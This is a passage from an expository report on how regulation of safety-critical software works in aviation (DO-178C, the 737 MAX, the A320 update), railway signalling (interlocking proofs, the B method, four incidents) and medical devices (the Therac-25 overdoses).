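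The main argument at Level D concludes that the software is correct from two premises: that the high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements, and that the program on the aircraft's computer satisfies the high-level requirements. To conclude that the software is also safe, one has to assume that a separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements. Objectives about planning, configuration management and quality assurance belong to a supporting argument about whether the evidence for the main argument's two premises can be trusted.

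This structure helps explain why more checks of correctness should make software suitable for more dangerous uses, a question Rushby raised. Holloway and Graydon found that Levels A and B differ only in the confidence they require. Software at both levels has to meet the same claim, but Level A requires stronger grounds for believing it. This fits the idea that assurance makes a program more likely to be free of dangerous faults, although the argument includes no figure for that probability.

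It also shows how much depends on work outside the standard. If the system requirements make the pitch limit rely on one sensor that can fail, a team can meet every objective and still deliver software that follows its requirements but flies the aircraft into the ground. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes soon demonstrated this danger. If the safety engineers grade the function as Level D when it should be Level A, the team will do too little checking. Holloway and Graydon therefore conclude that DO-178C alone would not serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements, as is common in commercial software. They also doubt that aviation can keep safety assessment and software development separate as software takes over more functions.

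They also found weaknesses within the standard. Its documents are supposed to be complete, but no objective requires a developer to show that the requirements are complete. Some assessors may demand this anyway, which could explain part of the variation companies report in the effort needed for approval.

The researchers could find no stated reason for many of the objectives. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to. The objectives may all be useful, but a regulator cannot tell from the text which ones a different kind of software could do without.

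Holloway and Graydon thought an approach based on explicit arguments was feasible, and the FAA was already drafting a short set of "overarching properties" for an optional alternative to the standard. In June 2019, officials from the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, joined industry representatives in a task force to develop a way of assessing other standards and methods.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

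The 2011 edition is still current, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Much of it is older, because the committee had instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B, from 1992. In December 2025, RTCA's management committee approved plans to update the document on tools, the supplement on models and a volume of supporting information, but not DO-178C itself (RTCA, *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary*, 2026).

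European specialists are also preparing a lighter standard for drones, small aircraft and other lower-risk uses. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in July 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-356*, 2026). The draft sets minimum development processes but doesn't prescribe detailed methods.

A new supplement, DO-395, would make a larger change, because it covers off-the-shelf and open-source software. Such software usually lacks the requirements, trace links and review records that DO-178C calls for, and an aircraft maker cannot easily create them afterwards. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in February 2025. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) still listed the supplement as work in progress, to accompany a new edition of its guidance on airborne software. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*, the listing for the group writing the European edition, gives June 2027 as the target for a first revision.

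That revision is meant to address Levels A and B. At the December 2025 meeting, a representative of the avionics company Garmin asked what regulators thought of using off-the-shelf software at those levels. An FAA official replied that the agency wanted to see the finished document, and how companies used it, before deciding.

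## Avionics: the safety record and how much of it the rules explain

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels (2014) wrote in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had blamed software failure for the loss of one carrying passengers. Daniels found this comforting but also surprising, because there was no public data on how well the standard works.

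Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once occurred when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. According to Rushby, warning systems that would be impossible without software have largely ended such accidents.

The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in a shifting wind. Its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow an aircraft after landing, until sensors showed the aircraft was firmly on the ground. That took several seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The accident does not count against the claim because the software followed its requirements, but different software might have stopped the aircraft sooner.

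Other failures ended without a crash. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing away from Perth pitched up without a command from the pilots. Australian investigators found that a software error in a unit measuring the aircraft's motion had caused it to start using a sensor that had failed four years earlier. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three data units was sending false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control software rejected most false readings but could not handle two bursts 1.2 seconds apart. Rushby describes another incident in which false signals from the engines' thrust reversers made an aircraft retract its slats during take-off. Slats, on the front of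 the wing, provide extra lift at low speed.

Daniels worries that the good safety record depends less on automation than people suppose, because a pilot was there to take over when the 777's automation failed. He sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to take over. If so, the same software could have a worse record in future.

### Wrong requirements, correctly coded

Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels found that in most of the incidents in a collection compiled by Peter Ladkin, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance. The Qantas A330 incident fits this description because the aircraft's designers had not anticipated that pattern of false readings.

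We would expect this from the way DO-178C works. It requires several checks of the software against its requirements. These can catch programming mistakes, but a mistaken requirement can pass all of them because the code and the tests both match it. Rushby thinks the weak point is the handover from the engineers who write the system requirements to the team that turns them into software requirements.

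The finding is some of the best available evidence that the rules work, at least against programming errors. But companies do not publish their internal defect data, so outsiders usually learn about a fault only after it has caused an incident, and the reports would not include programming errors that have not yet done any harm. Rushby also found some of the known flaws so bad that he wondered how the software had passed DO-178B.

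### Why Rushby doubts one in a billion

Rushby calls software "perfect" if it has no dangerous faults, including faults in its requirements. For a system that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, the probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is:

P(fail) = P(fail given perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fail given imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so the first product is zero. Assessors can only put upper limits on the two remaining probabilities, which gives an upper limit on the result:

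P(fail) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fail given imperfect)

Regulators can work on either factor. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) to 1 and typically require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they accepted that good development work reduced P(imperfect) to one in 10, testing would only have to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which takes about a tenth as many tests.

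Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on P(imperfect). If the safety record proved that Level A software met its target of one failure in a billion hours, DO-178B would have to let through only about one imperfect program in a billion.

Rushby does not believe this. By 2011 software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and those programs had flown far less than a billion hours. He estimated that recent software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers test the complete aircraft extensively, although they do not count this towards compliance with DO-178B. Rushby thought it plausible that this testing limited P(fail given imperfect) to one in 1,000. Dividing one in 10 million by one in 1,000 gives a P(imperfect) of about one in 10,000,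 which is 100,000 times worse than one in a billion.

These figures are rough, and Rushby admits to cutting corners, for instance by mixing failures per demand with failures per hour. He does not discuss the objection that the limit of one in a billion applies to catastrophic failures, and none of the incidents he counted was a catastrophe. One failure in 10 million hours is the limit for the next class down, "hazardous", so software with that record might still have met its targets. But some of these flights could have ended much worse.

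### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both accidents involved a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had new engines and tended to pitch up when its angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

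FAA (2020) describes how MCAS went wrong. It used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and false data from that sensor activated it. The pilots could correct the stabiliser with a switch on their controls, but MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed.

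The rule against catastrophic single failures did not prevent this design, because Boeing had not classed the failure as catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. The FAA allows major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. Boeing's assumption about pilots was wrong in both accidents. The crews faced several alerts and misleading instruments as well as the moving stabiliser, and could not manage them all.

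The FAA asked specialists from ten aviation authorities and NASA to examine how the MAX had gained approval. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it for low speeds, and in doing so made a fairly mild function much more aggressive. Christopher Hart, who led the review, asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences.

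Boeing engineers acting for the FAA did much of the checking. Reviewers of the certification found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and reported signs of undue pressure on these engineers. They did not consider delegation unsafe in itself.

A rule about modified aircraft made the problem harder to see. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as a new version of it. For a new version, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover how they added up, how systems interacted or how pilots would respond. Hart warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

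As with the Warsaw accident, whether the MAX crashes were software failures depends on the definition. One definition counts only software that fails to meet its requirements, and nobody has yet traced a crash to certified software failing in that way. The MAX software carried out Boeing's design, and the FAA's account of the causes does not include a programming error. By Rushby's test, MCAS was plainly imperfect, because its requirements were wrong. This test is more useful to passengers, who are no safer when the mistake is in a requirement than when it is in the code. Much of the repair was in software. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. A new monitor detects and stops false commands to the stabiliser.

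Counted this way, the crashes support Rushby's doubts. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft had been in service, for less than two years. Even flying nonstop, they would have flown only about 7 million hours, so two losses give a rate more than 250 times the limit of one per billion hours. The failure was in the safety assessment, which comes before the software standard is applied. Boeing had not designed MCAS to meet that limit, so DO-178B was not solely to blame.

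### The A320 update

A more recent case shows what regulators can do once certified software is in service. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

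The suspect component was an elevator aileron computer, which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. In an alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus traced the weakness to computers running software version L104. EASA states that a software update had introduced the weakness. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

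EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. Airlines had to replace L104 with an older version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight, though they could first make a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, ch-aviation reported, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed work by 1 December.

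The direct cost was small. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour, or $255, for each of about 550 aircraft on the US register that might need the change. This estimate excludes the cost of parts and cancelled flights.

In July 2026 EASA replaced the emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the original requirement, defines the affected computers more clearly and lets airlines install approved versions other than L103+. The NTSB's record describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB was still investigating.

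This weakness in the flight control software of one of the world's most common airliners passed certification. But one incident without serious injuries led to a compulsory repair of the whole fleet within about a month. That required an airline to report the event, a manufacturer able to identify every aircraft with the faulty version, and regulators with the power to ground them. The safety record therefore reflects what happens after approval as well as before it.

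The FAA used the same powers to less effect after the Lion Air crash. It issued an emergency directive within nine days, but only to tell pilots which procedure to follow. The aircraft kept flying with the original MCAS software until after the second crash.

### What the code itself shows

If the rules cause the good record, software that has been through more of the required work should have fewer defects. Daniels knew of no public data on defect rates at any level of DO-178B. The closest substitute is a study that Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ described in the magazine CrossTalk (2003). Analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on military aircraft software and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

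Daniels disputes the apparent implication of this result, that the extra work at Level A, including MC/DC, achieves little. Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, and explains in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The analysts also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. In an earlier message, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), Daniels said that "in many cases" the analysis came before testing was complete.

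Daniels was recalling work from more than 20 years before, and he makes his living from this kind of software. But his explanation fits another of German's findings, that Level A and B code contained surprising amounts of code that could never run. Measuring test coverage is partly meant to find such code, so its presence suggests that the developers had not finished that step. If the comparison was made before the extra checks were complete, it cannot show whether they work.

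The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never made safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The FAA's delegated reviewer rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. This is only one case, but here the rules kept bad software off an aircraft, an effect that a count of defects in approved software would not measure.

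Programming language appeared to matter more than the level. The one program written in SPARK, a restricted language designed for mathematical analysis, had four anomalies per thousand lines. Programs in C had many more on average, although the best C program had fewer than the average for Ada, the language on which SPARK is based.

Daniels proposed an experiment to settle the question. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. A second would verify the same program to Level C, then do the additional work for Levels B and A, recording how many defects each step found and how much effort it took. He warned that without such evidence, a regulator trying to save money might remove the requirement that matters most.

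### What companies would do without the rules

*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey for the FAA that asked about this more directly. The survey received replies from 300 developers, managers and delegated reviewers in the US aviation industry. It asked how much time and money each respondent's company would spend on an activity if DO-178B did not require it. Only people with Level A experience answered the questions about MC/DC.

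| Activity | Would do the same or almost as much | Consider it somewhat or extremely valuable | Consider its cost substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 24% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Traceability | 66% | 87% | 55% |
| Independent checks | 58.5% | 82% | 47% |
| Quality assurance | 73% | 57% to 79%, depending on the objective | 32% |

For MC/DC, 61% said their companies would do substantially less and 10% said they would do none. Another 7% called its cost nearly prohibitive.

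Most respondents also found traceability expensive, so cost alone does not explain the difference. But traceability helps the developer. Nearly all the respondents used it to check that they had covered the requirements, and 81% used it to work out what a change would affect. A company that has to maintain a program for decades has good reason to pay for traceability.

MC/DC offers developers less in return. Of the Level A respondents, 12% had never found an error with it and 59% rarely had. Yet 21 of the 116 people who had found errors said some were safety-critical. One respondent said these errors were rare but the hardest to find. A check that costs a lot on every project and occasionally prevents a disaster can be worthwhile for passengers even if it isn't for the company that pays for it.

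These answers suggest that the market would support much of DO-178B without a mandate, and that the mandate matters most for expensive checks against rare failures. This fits the National Research Council's account, in which firms supply as much dependability as their customers will pay for. The answers do not show that MC/DC is worth its cost. Half the Level A respondents thought it had little or no value, and if they were right, dropping it would save money without reducing safety.

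The survey measured opinions rather than behaviour. The researchers could not choose respondents at random, and participants in a programme to reduce certification costs had a reason to exaggerate what they would cut. On the other hand, the respondents worked in a regulated industry, and if the requirement disappeared, a company that intended to keep doing the work might have to compete with others that had stopped. Better tools have probably also reduced the cost of MC/DC since 1999.

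Airlines are unusually well placed to judge the software they buy, because they fly it every day and employ engineers to study its faults. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that US airlines had avoided newer versions of the 737 MAX's flight management software for years because of glitches, preferring a version released nearly a decade earlier. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

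One software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX can make an automatic navigation function unavailable after a missed approach, when the pilots have broken off a landing and are already busy. The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024. In autumn 2026 the fault briefly delayed certification of the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, until the FAA decided that it was not a safety risk because pilots kept full control and received clear warnings. Boeing was still developing a permanent repair, according to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026).

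The used-car model does not explain why the faults lasted, because buyers in this market could recognise the defects and refuse the product. An airline that already owns a 737 cannot easily get its flight management software from a competitor, so Boeing and its supplier have less reason to fix faults quickly. The FAA was deciding whether the software was safe, not whether it worked well.

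## Railway signalling: a safe default state and mathematical proof

A railway can usually stop its trains when its software fails, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. This gives signalling engineers a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm. The rules that keep trains apart are also simple enough to write as logic, so engineers have sometimes been able to prove that software obeys them.

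### Two routes that share a set of points

An interlocking is the part of a signalling system that prevents conflicting train movements. Engineers divide the track into sections and define routes, each running from one signal to the next. Before the interlocking turns a signal green, it checks that the sections ahead are empty and that the points, the movable rails where tracks join, are locked in the right position.

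Suppose the tracks from two platforms join at one set of points. Route A, from platform 1, needs the points set one way, and route B, from platform 2, needs them set the other way. The rule to prove is that the two routes can never be clear at the same time.

The computer repeats its calculation several times a second. Let A and B mean that a route is clear now, and a and b that the signaller is asking for it. A programmer might write:

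- new A = a and not B
- new B = b and not A

Each line checks the other route, so the program looks right. To prove the rule, an engineer has to show that it holds at start-up, when neither route is clear, and that no calculation can break it. The proof fails. If neither route is clear and both requests arrive together, both new values are true and both signals turn green. Testers could easily miss this, because the requests have to arrive within the same fraction of a second. Changing the last line repairs the program:

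- new B = b and not A and not new A

Now the two new values cannot both be true, whatever the signaller does.

The repaired program is still dangerous. Once a train has passed its signal, route A is no longer clear, so the program could clear route B and move the points while the train is on them without breaking the rule. Engineers need a further rule that keeps the points locked until the train has left them, and the proof cannot show that this rule is missing.

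A large station has many routes, so engineers usually avoid writing a new set of rules for each station. According to *Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on explaining failed proofs, they write the safety condition once in general terms, then combine it with a description of the particular track layout and a model of its interlocking.

### How computers reach the safe state

Older signalling equipment fails safely because of its physical design. In a track circuit, a current through the rails holds a relay closed while a section of track is empty. When a train enters, its wheels divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also opens the relay and turns the signal red.

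A faulty computer can produce any output, so engineers compare the outputs of several computers. In a common arrangement, two computers run the same calculation, and a simple circuit lets a signal turn green only while they agree. Nobody needs to know which computer is wrong, because red is safe in either case. With three computers, two that agree can outvote the third and keep trains moving. Flight controls cannot switch off after a disagreement, so their designers need a way to keep operating on the correct output. Comparison protects against hardware faults, but it cannot catch a programming mistake if every computer runs the same program.

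The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes a computer falling back to the safe state in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). On this Welsh line, a control computer authorises each train to move over a stretch of track. One night in October 2017, the computer received a request from one train for track it had already assigned to another. It restarted, as designed, which briefly delayed three trains. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year and were a nuisance but not dangerous in themselves.

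### The European standards and the independent assessor

European signalling suppliers work to three linked standards. EN 50126 covers safety management for the whole system, EN 50128 covers software, and EN 50129 covers the approval of individual systems. EN 50716, published in 2023, replaced EN 50128 and also covers software on board trains.

The software process resembles the one in DO-178C. RAIB notes that under EN 50128 the customer should play a significant part in writing the system requirements.

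Functions that keep trains apart usually need SIL 4, the highest grade. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers their speed limits and permission to move on a screen in the cab. Under its specification, the system may let a train exceed its safe speed or distance no more than twice in a billion hours. As with aircraft, nobody can confirm that rate by testing before the system enters service.

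The supplier therefore writes safety cases. EN 50129 distinguishes cases for a reusable product, for a combination of products in one type of use, and for a single installation. An independent safety assessor, a specialist firm outside the project, reviews them. On the Cambrian line, the assessor reported to a panel that decided whether to accept the system. Network Rail, which owns the track, chaired the panel.

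EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof for SIL 3 and SIL 4 software but also allows suppliers to rely on testing. The best-known use of proof, on the Paris Métro, began before the standard existed.

### Line 14 and the B method

RATP, the Paris transport operator, turned to mathematical proof after tests missed safety faults in SACEM, a computerised train control system it introduced in the late 1980s. Bonvoisin (2016) recalls in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that track trials exposed unsafe behaviour after the validation tests had finished. Experts then found safety faults by proof, without software tools. One of these experts, Jean-Raymond Abrial, invented the B method. RATP paid for tools to support it and in 1995 required its supplier, Matra Transport, to use B for the software protecting trains on line 14, a new driverless line.

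Developers using B begin with an abstract specification, in which they use sets and logic to state what must be true but not how to compute it. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) gives examples from a later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. The shuttle's specification includes the set of occupied blocks of track, and a safety property requires this set to contain every block where a detector registers a train.

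The developers then refine the specification in steps, each closer to a program. At Roissy, the set of occupied blocks became a table marking each block true or false. A linking statement defined the abstract set as exactly the blocks marked true.

At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are claims to be proved. According to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), these include claims that the starting values satisfy the required properties, that every operation preserves those properties, and that each refinement conforms to the version before it. The tool proves most of them automatically, and people guide it through the rest.

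The final version contains only constructs that a translator can turn directly into a language such as Ada, with no sets or statements about "every block". The translator could contain a mistake. The Roissy developers gained some protection against this by producing two Ada translations of the same model and using a checking tool.

The developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B for line 14. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) repeats figures that Abrial published for both projects.

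| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada code produced | 86,000 lines | 158,000 lines |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that people had to guide | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Labour on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The last row leaves out most of the work. At Roissy, the developers' cost breakdown implies that proof of all kinds took about 27% of the labour. The abstract model, including its proofs, took 55%, and a third of that was spent studying the specification documents and asking questions about them. The developers did no unit tests, but they inspected the model against the documents because no proof could show that it described the intended railway.

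*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody detected a bug in line 14's software after the proof was complete, in either testing or service since October 1998. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software was still reliable after the line's latest extension.

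None of these sources is independent. CLEARSY develops the B tools and employs Lecomte and colleagues, and Bonvoisin worked for RATP. The record is also too short to demonstrate SIL 4. If we count the whole line as one system running nonstop from October 1998 to June 2024, it ran for about 225,000 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, a perfect record over that time shows only that dangerous failures happen less often than about once in 75,000 hours. SIL 4 requires them to be more than a thousand times rarer.

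RATP's later experience is better evidence that proof finds bugs that testing misses. Since 2010, RATP has applied its own proof method to train control software that suppliers had developed in other ways. Bonvoisin reports that each time, the proof revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed, and the suppliers could fix them before the software entered service. He does not say how many bugs were found. RATP also found that replacing validation tests with proof cut validation work by roughly 25%. Proof costs about as much as testing the first time it is used on a product, and the savings come when the software changes.

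The mandate was only partly responsible for this. EN 50128 accepts testing, and it was the customer, RATP, that required formal methods for line 14. European procurement law stopped RATP from insisting on B in its later contracts, so it asked for B or a method of equivalent proving power, and some suppliers offered methods that involved no proof. Lecomte and colleagues observe that companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or customer requires them, or if the methods make some task about ten times faster.

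The method has since spread. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom control system with code generated from B. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a European research project projected that the benefits of adopting formal methods would be about five times the cost, although a projection is weaker evidence than measured savings.

### What failed in four incidents

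| Incident | Harm | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, China, July 2011 | 40 deaths, 172 injuries | Equipment design and operation |
| Cambrian Coast line, Wales, October 2017 | None | Requirements, which did not call for an independent data path |
| Joo Koon, Singapore, November 2017 | 37 injuries | Requirements, which did not cover a combination of faults |
| Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, March 2019 | Two drivers briefly in hospital | Code, after a poorly documented change |

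At Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into the back of another in what Yang and Cao (2012) call China's most serious railway crash since 2008. The official report, as Railway Gazette summarised it, found that a fuse had failed in a signal assembly. This apparently disabled train detection, and the equipment transmitted a false green signal. A technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed that one. A signal should turn red when a fuse fails, so the designers had got the most basic principle of signalling wrong. The report also blamed inadequate safety procedures and a poor emergency response, according to Han (2012).

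The Cambrian incident followed a restart of the control computer in October 2017. The computer lost its temporary speed limits whenever it restarted, so a separate subsystem had to send them again. That subsystem was only SIL 2, so to compensate, the designers had signallers check the limits on a screen against a printed list before trains could move. But the same software sent the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, the limits never reached the control computer, while the screen showed them all in force. The next morning a train ran at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning.

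The signallers' check could work only if the screen got its data by a separate path, but nobody had written that down as a requirement. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem when it asked for proof that somebody had independently assessed the subsystem. It gave this request its most serious rating, but then accepted a review by the French railway SNCF of a version still in development. The French project later moved its speed limits to permanent memory, which happened to remove the weakness, but neither the assessor nor Network Rail knew of the change.

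A stopped train is safe only if the signalling system can still locate it. At Joo Koon, a signalling fault had stopped a train at a station. According to the regulator's statement in Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*, a faulty circuit had removed the software protection around that train, and the train behind registered it as a three-car train instead of a six-car one and hit it.

Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, attributes the faults to running two signalling systems on one line. In a later reply, he added that they had to occur in a particular order, which the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated. Staff did not know that a train could lose its protection. In *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*, LTA cleared the operator and said that the software "had not been configured" for these conditions. The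 minister's account describes a missing requirement, although LTA's wording suggests a wrong setting.

In the Hong Kong collision, the signalling system broke the rule about shared points by letting two trains enter the same crossover, a track linking two lines, during a drill with no passengers on board. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traces the failure to a third control computer. MTR, the metro operator, had asked for it so that trains could keep running if the main computer and its backup both failed. To avoid passing on a fault, the first two did not copy all their data to the third, which had to rebuild the rest when it took over. A programming error from July 2017 stopped it from rebuilding the list of places where only one train may be at a time, so the crossover was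 not on the list when the drill switched control to the third computer. The third computer therefore created a hazard that a two-computer system could have avoided by stopping the trains.

The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive but omitted this item, so later checks of the code did not find the mistake. Consultants for EMSD concluded that the work met neither EN 50128 nor EN 50129, both of which the contract required.

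The independent assessor had warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in the supplier's safety work could lead to an accident, and wrote in February 2019 that it did not believe the system fully met the standards. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to decide whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with trains. MTR hired the assessor itself, which avoids Anderson's problem of vendors choosing lenient evaluators, but the assessor had no power to stop the tests. MTR later extended the assessor's work to cover these tests.

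### Proof beyond the software

A proof of the crossover rule would probably have exposed the Hong Kong error if it had covered the moment the third computer took over. On the Cambrian line, the developers had not written down the property that needed proving. Lecomte and colleagues point out more generally that software developed with B is not SIL 4 by itself, because safety also depends on the hardware and on a sound specification of the whole system. Bonvoisin thought engineers had almost mastered safety-critical software by 2016 but were far from mastering complete systems.

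Some engineers now use proof to check the argument that a whole system is safe, including its equipment and operating procedures. On New York's subway line 7, they used small models, each a page or two long, that non-experts could read. RATP began a similar project in 2016, and Lecomte and colleagues report that all of Paris's new automatic metro lines use the approach.

Engineers also check the data that describes each line, such as the positions of signals. Checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand used to take about six months, and the data kept changing. Once engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language, a computer can check the data in minutes. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies this approach to European train control and includes a plan for adding large language models to the process.

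## Medical devices: review before sale, recalls and control of changes

Like a railway signal, a radiotherapy machine has a simple safe state, with its beam off. On the Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from 1982, switching the beam off depended mainly on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients in the US and Canada massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

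### The Therac-25 overdoses

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times as strong struck a target to produce X-rays, which a filter weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in its path.

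An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing code from older machines.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program was setting the machine's magnets during that time, and a coding mistake made it check for corrections only at the start. One part of the program used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part kept the beam settings for X-rays. This is called a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of operations that run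 at the same time.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. It also wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but simulations after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000.

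AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the centre put the machine back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will, which took practice because it appeared only when they typed fast enough.

AECL's quality manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, that much use would show only that failures happened less than about once in 900 hours, by the 3/*T* rule. The company's safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

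The Therac-20 had the same programming error as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew whenever new students practised on the Therac-20, and traced this to their unusual ways of editing the settings. The hardware had stopped the beam each time. Because the same error killed patients on the Therac-25, this is unusually direct evidence for protection that does not depend on the software.

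Correcting the error would not have made the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987 a different fault caused a fatal overdose to a patient in Yakima, Washington. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a section of code, and whenever it was zero, the program skipped a check of the turntable's position.

### What regulators did and changed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the problem late. After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and the company said no. The hospital had no duty to tell the FDA, because the reporting rules covered only manufacturers and importers. AECL later assured other hospitals that it knew of no similar accidents. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report as well.

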